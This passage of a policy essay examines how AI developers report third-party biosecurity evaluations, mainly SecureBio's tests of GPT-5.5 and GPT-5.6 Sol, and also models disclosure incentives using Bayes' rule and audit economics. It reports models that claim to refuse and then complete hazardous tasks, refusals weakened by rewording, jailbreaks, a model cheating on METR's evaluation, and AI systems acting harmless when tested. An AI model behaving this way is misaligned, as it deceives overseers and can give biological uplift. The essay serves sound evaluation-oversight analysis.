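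In SecureBio's results, the model sometimes earned points on attempts in which it claimed to be refusing. As a made-up example, suppose a model attempts a task 20 times, states a refusal in 14 attempts, and earns 10 of 20 possible points. The six attempts without a refusal can account for at most six points, so at least four came from attempts with a stated refusal. SecureBio's reported score exceeded the share of attempts without a refusal on at least three of the nine ABLE tasks, including one on which the model had stated a refusal in every attempt.

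Ordinary scoring would miss these safeguard failures. Assessors often correct for refusals by discarding every attempt that contains one, which makes sense for measuring capability but removes the attempts in which the safeguard failed. SecureBio reports scores with and without this correction for ABLE, so readers can see the difference. For ABC-Bench, it either counts refusals as zero or leaves them out, and the problem was noticed only because somebody looked at the submitted answers.

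SecureBio's summary called the refusals "relatively robust", but Kaufman later called the safeguards on these benchmarks "illusory". The two descriptions would give readers very different impressions of the model, though they partly concern different tests, since the summary is about the conversations.

Kaufman's word "illusory" is fair for the ABLE task on which GPT-5.5 refused every time but often did much of the work anyway. It is too strong for the rest of the evidence, because SecureBio found that the model sometimes continued after refusing, and many of the answers were incomplete. The word also applies only to the model's own refusals. OpenAI's filters were off and might have caught some of these answers in the released product. Kaufman was also arguing that the pending grant had not softened the report, and so had a reason to emphasise how critical it was.

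"Relatively robust" is too generous even for the conversations, where some refusals included part of the answer. A fairer summary would have been that GPT-5.5 usually withheld practical detail in conversation but, on the agent tasks, often helped after refusing.

### What OpenAI kept from the GPT-5.5 report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026, updated 24 April) has a short section on SecureBio's assessment. The table compares that section with SecureBio's own report.

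| Subject | SecureBio | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Two pre-release versions, 2 to 9 April, filters off | The same |
| Scores on the four knowledge tests | All four, with margins of error and refusal rates | None, only that the model was the best or among the best |
| Human comparison | Better than the experts on each test, with the exception explained | Better than all the experts |
| Protein-design tasks | Scores with and without refused attempts | On par with released models after correcting for refusals |
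| Answers given after a refusal | Described for both sets of agent tasks and the conversations | Not mentioned |
| Weakening refusals by rewording | Reported | Not mentioned |
| Refusals compared with GPT-5.4's | Consistent with GPT-5.4's | "Stronger guardrails" than the previous leading OpenAI model |
| Resistance to determined attackers | Not systematically tested | The same |
| Overall concern | Help with sophisticated planning by experts | The same, in almost identical words |
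| Difference from the released model | Not mentioned | Slight, and SecureBio plans to repeat its tests |

Most of OpenAI's text closely follows SecureBio's opening summary. OpenAI kept the summary's least favorable conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts plan remains a critical biosecurity concern. It also reported that SecureBio was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a motivated user.

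SecureBio put the finding about answers after refusals in the body of its report but not in the summary, and OpenAI left it out of the card. OpenAI did keep the comparison that excludes refused attempts and the remark that a high refusal rate limited the analysis. Someone who reads only the card would probably take the high refusal rate as a sign of caution. SecureBio is partly responsible, because anyone condensing a long report will start with its summary.

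SecureBio called GPT-5.5's behaviour consistent with that of earlier leading OpenAI models, but OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings as showing that GPT-5.5 had stronger guardrails than GPT-5.4. This difference is harder to explain as the result of OpenAI shortening SecureBio's account. SecureBio may have sent OpenAI a draft that described stronger guardrails and then revised its opinion.

OpenAI's later figures support SecureBio's published wording. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that, without filters, GPT-5.5 responded acceptably to 95.8% of severe hazardous biology prompts and 92.6% of dual-use ones, compared with 96.1% and 95.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, but SecureBio warned against drawing a conclusion from that result because GPT-5.4's filters were on and GPT-5.5's were off.

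### GPT-5.6 Sol

The next table compares SecureBio's summary post on GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's card, since these are the two accounts most readers will see.

| Subject | SecureBio | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | 68% on World-Class Bio; about 54% on virology and 60% on molecular biology in a footnote | All four scores: 53.5%, 60.0%, 68.4% and 68.3% |
| World-Class Bio compared with GPT-5.5 | About nine points higher | About nine points higher, with GPT-5.5 at 59.7% |
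| Rebuilding published biological AI tools | Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance | The railfree version reached 85%, and GPT-5.5 had reached 82% |
| Protein-design tasks | Best result on every task Sol attempted; refused the highest-level planning | Not mentioned |
| DNA-screening task, railfree version | Record score, using a known and inconvenient method | The same |
| DNA-screening task, safeguarded version | Refused outright | Not mentioned |
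| Hazardous information in conversation | Occasionally, with filters off | Not mentioned |
| Help to experts | "Meaningful" | "Substantial" for some, including laboratory experts with little computing experience |
| BioTIER safeguard test | Refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's omissions do not all favour OpenAI. It reported the railfree version's record on the DNA-screening task but left out the reassuring fact that the safeguarded version had refused. It also described the help Sol could give in stronger terms than SecureBio's post did.

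Some conclusions require both accounts. On rebuilding published tools, OpenAI's figures are 82% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for the railfree version of Sol, which lacks the safeguards. SecureBio's post gives 82% for Sol itself, the version that customers received. If the figures are comparable, Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at this task only without the safeguards.

The nine-point gain on World-Class Bio also depends on which GPT-5.5 score is used. OpenAI's card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 59.7%, but SecureBio's April report gave it 53.2%, which would make the gain about 15 points. Refusals alone cannot explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9% of the questions in April, and excluding them would raise its score to about 56%. SecureBio probably tested the released version later, as OpenAI had said it planned to do. Neither the post nor the card mentions the change in score, although it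 affects how fast the models seem to be improving.

#### Did Sol refuse 66% or 94%?

The most important figure missing from OpenAI's card is Sol's score of 66% on SecureBio's BioTIER, where the best models score more than 90%. The card gives a very different impression, reporting that Sol responded acceptably to 94.3% of severe biology prompts on OpenAI's own test, a result OpenAI calls a slight regression from GPT-5.5.

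Both figures may be right. OpenAI drew its prompts from synthetic examples, red teaming and real use, and judged responses against its own policy. The model can pass without refusing, as long as its response contains nothing unsafe. BioTIER counts refusals of prompts that SecureBio's experts think no model should answer. The two organisations agree almost exactly on harmless questions, where OpenAI found that Sol responded appropriately 98.9% of the time, so they seem to differ mainly over what counts as dangerous.

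OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so frequent refusals and account bans would cause real difficulty even if some answers got through. This is plausible for a novice who has to ask about everything, but less reassuring when the attacker is an experienced scientist stuck on one step.

The 66% figure can also quickly become outdated. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost 30% more likely to refuse BioTIER's hazardous prompts within three months, after Google added refusals outside the model. Gemini remained just as willing to answer the permitted prompts. OpenAI could make a similar change to Sol at any time without readers of SecureBio's post knowing.

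OpenAI may have left the result out because of timing. SecureBio ran BioTIER after Sol's limited release on 26 June, and a note dated 27 June in the card suggests that OpenAI had already written much of it. But OpenAI published the card on 9 July and added results from its own automated red teaming on 3 August, so it could have added SecureBio's result too.

### Findings that reach the public secondhand

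Many assessors publish nothing themselves, so readers have only the developer's account. For example, the GPT-5.5 card reports that CAISI tested a version close to the released model and another that refused less. According to OpenAI, the tests did not indicate a broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't give the number of scenarios, the scores, or what would have counted as a broad increase, and its statement doesn't rule out a narrow but serious one.

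The GPT-5.6 card gives even less detail. Four unnamed private organisations spent more than a month from 3 June looking for universal jailbreaks in the biological and cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It does not say how many jailbreaks they found, how many concerned biology, or whether the testers agreed that the fixes worked.

OpenAI's account of UK AISI's work in the same card is much more useful. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find more. OpenAI would find it hard to misquote a government body, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI also labels its paragraph on METR's evaluation as its own summary, which it does not do for its paragraphs on SecureBio, and gives its own explanation of why Sol cheated so often. The label lets readers separate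 METR's findings from OpenAI's interpretation, and METR's report is public, so readers can check the summary against it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 paraphrases nearly all of its outside biology work, including Frontier Design Group's crop-defence exercise and the ratings by the unnamed panel of specialists. Anthropic does not seem to have made these findings look much better than they were, since it disclosed mixed results from both.

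But readers can't test that impression. SecureBio's decision to publish its own report is the only reason they know that it and OpenAI described GPT-5.5's refusals differently. If Anthropic had changed one of Frontier Design Group's judgements in the same way, nobody outside the two organisations could have noticed.

### What SecureBio leaves out by choice

SecureBio's own reports are also incomplete, partly by design. SecureBio replaces hazardous words with bracketed labels and withholds most of its test questions, including those in World-Class Bio, which Mueller and Donoughe list as non-public.

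Some of this secrecy protects the tests from the developers. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, because a company that knew which questions its model had failed could train it on those topics. SecureBio also regularly compares results on the private questions with results on the ones it has shared, since a model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. It plants distinctive strings of text in its tests and looks for questions that have leaked.

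Readers cannot see the test questions, so they cannot check what a score means. A model that scores 64.7% on the human-pathogen test might be strong on routine cell culture and weak on the techniques that matter for misuse, or the reverse, and the average does not show which.

#### Telling SecureBio's cuts from OpenAI's

The bracketed labels clearly show what kind of information SecureBio removed, such as a dual-use objective or a correct answer, and the missing words are obviously hazardous. The redactions don't affect the conclusion, since a reader can still see that the model named a suitable tool right after declining to recommend one.

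Other cuts might leave no trace. If OpenAI had asked SecureBio to drop a paragraph about how its filters work, the published report would just be a paragraph shorter. SecureBio promises to say whether redactions affect its conclusions, which would help with such an omission. But the promise covers redactions for both information hazards and protected intellectual property, and SecureBio does not commit to saying which was the reason or who asked for the cut.

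The GPT-5.5 report, which probably predates the promise, does not say whether its redactions mattered. It also does not say whether OpenAI reviewed the text, whereas METR disclosed this at the top of its report on Sol.

Comparing an assessor's report with the developer's account can reveal results that one organisation left out, as with Sol's 66%, but not results that both left out, which are the ones readers would most like to know about.

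### Measured against a reporting standard

The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues can be used to judge how complete a report is without relying on the assessor's or the developer's account. Its six-part checklist covers the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's ability, the model's results, the human comparison, and the interpretation. The standard was written for developers' reports on question sets, so it fits agent tasks and conversations less well. It measures only how clearly a test is reported, so a badly designed test could still do well on it. SecureBio staff helped write the standard, so SecureBio's reports should do well.

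SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report meets many of the requirements. It identifies the model version tested, the reasoning setting, the active safeguards and the software tools the model had. SecureBio repeated each test at least ten times, and the report usually gives margins of error and refusal rates.

The gaps are mostly in grading and interpretation. A model graded the plans on one ABLE task, but SecureBio does not name the model or say whether human experts agreed with its marks. It also doesn't say how many questions are in two of its four knowledge tests, or how it recruited the experts for the human comparison. Unlike OpenAI with its own tests, SecureBio doesn't set in advance what result would show the model to be dangerous or safe, so readers must decide how alarming 52.0% is.

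OpenAI's section on SecureBio in the GPT-5.5 card meets very few of the requirements because it has no scores, test sizes or sample questions. The section in the GPT-5.6 card is better because it has scores, but it gives no margins of error. OpenAI reports to a higher standard on its own test of laboratory troubleshooting. It explains that scientists wrote 156 questions from 52 protocols they had used themselves, that 12 experts with PhDs provided the comparison, and that the warning line was 36.4%. A developer could reasonably expect readers to find such details in the assessor's report, if the assessor publishes one.

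McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say how long they had to interpret the results before release. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April and OpenAI was already updating its card on 24 April, so the two organisations had at most about two weeks to interpret the results. Neither says how long it actually had.

The standard advises showing hazardous details to an independent party and publishing that party's statement. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI followed only the first part of this advice. It developed four unpublished scenarios involving novel biological threats and shared them with "select trusted third parties". It then used the material to create six harmless stand-in tasks, and reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from people attempting them. The card doesn't name the third parties or include a statement from them, so the public has only OpenAI's word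 that the scenarios are realistic and the tasks are a fair test.

The checklist also calls for disclosure of any notable disagreement about what the results mean. OpenAI and SecureBio both compared GPT-5.5's refusals with GPT-5.4's and published different findings, and neither has explained why they differ.

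## How much should an approved statement change a reader's mind?

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, to decide how far to believe a reassuring report that the developer approved. The answer depends on what the developer could do to the report. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has published how often real biology tests miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm.

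Suppose that before any testing, readers think there is a 30% chance that a new model gives serious uplift. An assessor then runs a test that ends in either an alarm or a reassurance. The test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the model gives serious uplift and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are harmless. The assessor raises an alarm about 240 of the dangerous models and 70 of the harmless ones. It reassures readers about the other 690, of which 630 are harmless and 60 are dangerous models that the test missed. The chance of serious uplift after a reassuring report is therefore 60 in 690, or about 9%. After an alarm, it is 240 in 310, or about 77%.

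Readers who start from a different figure can use the same test by multiplying their odds of danger by two-ninths (a 20% chance of reassurance if the model is dangerous, divided by a 90% chance if it is harmless). Someone who began with a 60% chance of danger should end at 25%, and someone who began at 10% should end at about 2%.

### When the developer blocks alarming reports

Now suppose the developer can veto any report and blocks all 310 alarming ones. The chance that a model with a reassuring report is dangerous is still 9%, because all 690 reassuring reports appear and 60 of them concern dangerous models.

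Blocking unfavourable reports does not make a favourable one weaker evidence, though it seems natural to discount it. The value of a favourable report depends on how often a dangerous model would receive one compared with a harmless model, and blocking unfavourable reports changes neither rate. But it would be a mistake to conclude from 690 favourable published reports and no unfavourable ones that the whole industry is safe, because an unfavourable report could never have appeared.

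The veto does make a missing report informative. If the public knows that a test took place and no report appears, it can infer, without seeing the details, that the model is one of the 310 that raised an alarm. The chance of serious uplift is then 77%.

Silence is more ambiguous in practice, since an assessor may be too busy to write a report. If a fifth of the reassuring reports never appeared for innocent reasons, the silent group would also include the 12 dangerous and 126 harmless models those reports covered. The chance that a model is dangerous after silence would then be 252 in 448, or about 56%.

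Silence is much less informative when the public does not know whether a test took place. Suppose developers secretly test half of 1,000 models. Of the 500 untested models, 150 are dangerous. Tests raise an alarm about 155 of the other 500, and developers block publication of those results. Of those 155 models, 120 are dangerous. The public therefore hears nothing about 655 models, 270 of which are dangerous, so a model the public hears nothing about has about a 41% chance of being dangerous.

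That is not far above the 30% readers started with, so a developer withholding an alarming result loses little by staying quiet. The rarer readers think testing is, the less suspicious they will be of silence. Silence would imply a chance of 32% if developers secretly tested one model in ten, and 65% if they tested nine in ten.

### When alarms are softened, or the developer picks the best report

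Blocking alarming reports does not make a published reassurance less trustworthy, but softening them does. Suppose a quarter of alarming results reach the public as reassuring ones, because the assessor tones them down or the developer edits them. The reassuring group then gains 60 dangerous models, for a total of 120, and an average of 17.5 harmless ones, for a total of 647.5. The chance that a model is dangerous after a reassuring report rises from 9% to about 16%.

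A reader who didn't know the rate of softening would still believe 9% when the figure should be 16%, and nothing in the report would correct the error.

A developer that can block single passages of an assessor's report, rather than only the whole report, can make the findings look milder. If an assessor reaches ten conclusions and the developer removes the two alarming ones, readers see a reassuring report even though the assessor was alarmed. OpenAI had a right of this kind over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it apparently did not use it.

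A developer can also leave every report unedited and publish only the one it likes best. Suppose it hires three assessors who work independently, each with a test as accurate as the original. All three would flag a dangerous model only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the developer would have a reassuring report to publish in the other 49% of cases, compared with 20% if it hired one assessor. At least one of the three would almost always clear a harmless model. Given the published report, the chance of serious uplift is about 17%.

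A reader who sees only one of the three reports loses more information than the gap between 9% and 17% reflects. If all three had been published and all were reassuring, the chance would be below 1%. If the other two assessors had raised alarms, the chance given all three reports would be 86%, but a reader who took the single report at face value would believe it was 9%.

This calculation depends on how independent the assessors are. Assessors who share question sets and ideas about which tasks are dangerous will tend to make the same mistakes. If three assessors always agreed, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them and the figure would stay at 9%, but three reassuring reports would also be no stronger evidence than one.

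Softening and choosing can also happen together. If there are three assessors and a quarter of each one's alarms are softened, the chance is still about 25% after a reassuring report, so the report gives the reader very little information.

### How much depends on the test

Each figure in the table is the chance of serious uplift, for a reader who starts at 30%. "Catches" means the share of dangerous models that trigger an alarm.

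| Accuracy of the test | Reassuring report, with or without a veto | Silence after an announced test | Silence when half of tests are secret and the rest never happen | Reassuring report, a quarter of alarms softened | Reassuring report, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, false alarms 10% | 9% | 77% | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| Catches 95%, false alarms 10% | 2% | 80% | 43% | 12% | 6% |
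| Catches 50%, false alarms 10% | 19% | 68% | 37% | 22% | 27% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms 30% | 11% | 53% | 37% | 18% | 18% |

The value of a reassuring statement depends mostly on how many dangerous models the test catches. Tripling the number of false alarms barely changes that value, but it makes silence after an announced test much less worrying.

Better tests are a good defence against a developer that chooses among assessors, because a developer with a dangerous model would then rarely find an assessor who misses the danger. They help less when reports soften alarming results. Even if the test caught every dangerous model, a model with a reassuring report would still have about a 10% chance of being dangerous if a quarter of the alarms were softened.

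Hiring an assessor known to be hard to alarm is like using a test that catches fewer dangerous models. If the assessor would raise an alarm about only half of them, its honest reassurance leaves a 19% chance that the model is dangerous.

A test may catch few dangerous models, however good the assessor's judgement, because the models refuse the questions or behave differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models the second problem as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may have goals its makers did not intend. The system gains nothing if the evaluator decides not to deploy it, so if it can recognise a test, it has a reason to look harmless until deployment. A good test is therefore one that the system cannot tell apart from real use.

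### Why economists treat silence as bad news

Economists worked out the logic of the 77% figure decades ago, for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by stating the true number.

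Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

Economists call the process unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain it with student grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so every silent student above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal their grades too. This continues until only the students with the lowest grades have nothing to gain from revealing them.

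An AI developer should face the same pressure when the public knows about a test. Results vary in how worrying they are, and a developer with a mildly worrying one would rather publish it than have readers assume the worst.

Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, much like a developer that publishes the best of three reports. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. This works only because he knows how many facts there are, and readers of a system card usually don't know how many assessors the developer hired.

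### Why the argument fails when tests are secret

Unravelling breaks down if outsiders cannot tell whether the seller has any evidence. Milgrom assumed that a buyer could check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where the buyer cannot check it for others to explore. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business itself.

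*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) restates the argument that a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent. Investors who hear nothing must allow for both possibilities, because a manager who has learned nothing cannot prove it.

Dye's formula for the chance that a silent seller has no information reproduces the 41% figure. Half the models are untested, and testing the other half raises an alarm 31% of the time. Those alarms are blocked, so the chance that a silent model is untested is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.31), or 76%, and the chance that it has a blocked alarm is 24%. Weighting the 30% for untested models and the 77% for models with blocked alarms by those shares gives 41%.

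Dye's model still predicts a good deal of disclosure. Smith notes that the threshold below which sellers hide their news is always lower than the average, so they still reveal slightly disappointing news. They hide only the worst news, which is the news that matters most in biology.

Uncertainty about whether a test was conclusive works in the same way. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test occasionally gives no clear answer. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Biology tests give developers many opportunities to do the same, because a model's refusals can make a result inconclusive, as they did on SecureBio's protein-design tasks.

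A withheld assessment can also come out later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, observed that outsiders sometimes learn bad news on their own, and management then releases information showing that things are not as bad as outsiders feared. The timing suggests that management had the information all along. If a university group published an alarming result about a released model and the developer responded with a milder assessment dated before the launch, readers would learn that the developer had withheld it.

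### Where the theory fits biosecurity badly

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can withhold information but cannot lie, so their models cover blocking and choosing but not softening. Grossman's buyers can also count the apples after they open the box. Readers of a biosecurity report have no similar way to check its claims, because they cannot run the model without its safeguards or see the test questions.

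For qualities that nobody can check directly, Grossman suggested a warranty against an event buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. That works badly here because the event might be an epidemic. No company could fully compensate for the harm, and investigators might never trace the epidemic to a model.

Silence also has to hurt the developer. Grossman's monopolist discloses because suspicious buyers would pay less, but most customers of an AI company want help with code or documents, and the people at risk from a biological attack may not be customers at all. Smith notes that sellers without bad news may also stay silent because they don't care about the price. Developers do care what regulators, investors and journalists think, so they are under some pressure to disclose, but probably less than sellers in a market for apples.

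Developers also have an honest reason for some silences, because disclosure can reveal trade secrets or hazardous information. Smith describes a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure itself does the seller some harm, so even sellers with moderately good news keep quiet. In the grades example, if revealing a grade did harm equal to losing 0.2 points, everyone below 2.4 would stay silent.

Smith reports a common criticism of such models, that the cost of disclosure should depend on how good the news is. In biology it clearly does, because the more dangerous an AI model's answers are, the more an assessor has to withhold. Heavy redaction for safety reasons is therefore weak evidence that the model gave dangerous answers.

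The theory also depends on readers being suspicious enough of omissions. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they had repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get almost no feedback, because nobody later tells them which omissions hid a worrying result.

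Companies are often more forthcoming than the models predict. Smith points out that managers frequently disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Some AI developers have also allowed unflattering findings to be published, so it is pessimistic to assume that a developer blocks every alarm. If developers blocked half of their alarms and published the rest, silence about secret tests would imply 36% instead of 41%.

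The example's least realistic assumption is that readers know the inputs. SecureBio's tests have no warning line set in advance, and without one nobody can say how often a test would miss a dangerous model. The percentages here are useful for comparing arrangements but should not be used as estimates for any real model.

### Announcing assessments before they start

Developers could fix this by announcing every engagement and its terms before testing begins. In the example with secret tests, readers would assign a 41% chance to all 655 models with no published report. If developers announced their tests, readers could separate the 500 untested models, at 30%, from the 155 tested models whose reports never appeared, at 77%. Readers would not need to see hazardous details or trade secrets to do this.

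Announcing the hiring of assessors also exposes a developer that chooses among them. If readers know that it hired three and only one has published a reassuring report, they can infer that the other two raised alarms and put the chance at 86%. In practice, readers would allow for delays and busy staff, but they would at least know which assessors to ask.

A developer has to announce an assessment before the results are known. Otherwise it would announce the assessments that went well and leave readers guessing about the rest. Announcing afterwards works only if the developer is required to do so, as under California's SB 53.

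An announcement should also give a date by which the assessor will publish either a report or a statement that it cannot publish one. Without a date, readers cannot tell a blocked report from a late one. Developers may object that announcing a test reveals an unreleased model. They could avoid revealing it by making a standing commitment, for example that a named assessor will examine every flagship model and publish within a month of its release.

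A more serious objection is that announcements might discourage testing. In the example, an announced test has a 69% chance of lowering readers' estimate to 9% and a 31% chance of raising it to 77%, which averages to the original 30%. A developer that fears the bad outcome more than it values the good one might prefer not to test. Voluntary announcements would therefore work better alongside a duty to test, or at least to disclose that no outsider has tested.

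Penalising developers that hide results might not make them disclose more. Dye found that, over a wide range of conditions, sellers disclose less often as the damages for withholding rise. This seems to be because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who has said nothing, which makes silence more attractive. The effect might not carry over to fines on AI developers, since the public would not receive the money, but it is a reason to check how a penalty would work before relying on it.

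Readers cannot detect softened findings from a list of engagements, because a softened report still appears on time and looks normal. Publishing the terms helps somewhat. A reader who knows that the developer may edit an assessor's conclusions can treat a reassuring report as closer to the 16% case than the 9% one. Economists have measured how often paid inspectors in other industries slant their findings, which gives some idea of how large the correction should be.

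## What happens in other fields when the inspected party pays the inspector?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at a randomly selected group of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors factories hired for themselves hid most violations, and that the new arrangement removed most of the false reports. Evidence from drug trials, credit ratings and company accounts is less conclusive because nobody assigned the payment arrangements at random, but those fields are in some ways closer to biosecurity testing.

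### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, Gujarat's more polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Under the scheme's existing safeguards, an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could lose it for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

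The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them in the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
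- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more, though average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect the checks. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in the band. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the colleges' readings violated the standard, but the auditors reported violations in only about 15%, so they hid about two-thirds of them.

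The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Readings of airborne particles still bunched below the limit more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had placed them, so better auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain the improvement. The terms of the job seem to have mattered more than the auditor's character.

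The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

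The researchers made the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a college had checked one of their clients. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors, which a two-year study could easily miss.

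Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the study. 3ie credits local conditions, including a history of court supervision and broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system was failing. The regulator had also been part of the research team from the start.

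### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, but academic physicians with reputations to protect often run them. Much of the companies' influence is over what those physicians may publish.

In 2006 the Danish physician Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues reported on 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor could have prevented publication because it owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as it accumulated, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the trial reports disclosed these facts, according to the study's Danish version, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (2006).

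*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) found much the same in a larger sample of 647 trial protocols (the documents that set out how a trial will run) from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to block publications or at least review them. The paper counts those two rights together because the wording was often too ambiguous to separate them. OpenAI's contract wording differs from its description of its review, which raises a similar difficulty.

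The published articles often omitted or misdescribed these agreements. The researchers could read the agreements for 268 trials that led to a journal article, and 197 of those articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors were free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions. An AI assessor's statement that its work is independent may be similarly unreliable if it does not quote the contract.

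The more recent trials are not much better. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013 and found such restrictions in 29 of the 32 that companies fully sponsored. In 13 of the 42, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on their manuscript, and in 21 the sponsor could delay publication. None of the consent forms told patients about any restriction. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the trial documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

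These studies show what sponsors could do. Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared the results of sponsored and unsponsored studies in a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. In the 2017 edition, they found that studies paid for by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, and that the usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap.

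Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation, if companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising. But a company can also get a flattering result from a careful trial by comparing its product with a weak treatment or emphasising the better outcomes. An AI developer could do something similar through its choice of tests or human comparison group, or the way it summarises the results, even if every score were correct.

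#### What journals and registries did about it

Medical journals had some leverage because academic careers depend on publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their ability to analyse, interpret and publish it. Editors may refuse an article if the sponsor controlled the right to publish.

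Since 2005 the committee's journals have also required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. If researchers never publish a registered trial's results, outsiders can see that the results are missing.

The restrictions persisted in the Danish trials of 2012 and 2013 despite the advice on contracts. Registration also has gaps. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could not find registry entries for 794 of 1,401 approved Danish trials, though some may have been registered, because the ethics committees' website gave too little information to rule this out.

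Companies have also redacted the documents that would reveal their control over trials. MDedge, a medical news publisher, reported on a study of trial protocols in which redactions were heaviest in the sections where earlier research had found the most problems, including data ownership and publication rights. Gøtzsche, who worked on the study, said the researchers could find no legitimate reason for the redactions. Biosecurity assessors often have a legitimate reason to redact, which is to withhold information that could help someone make a weapon, but that reason does not apply to contract terms.

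### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

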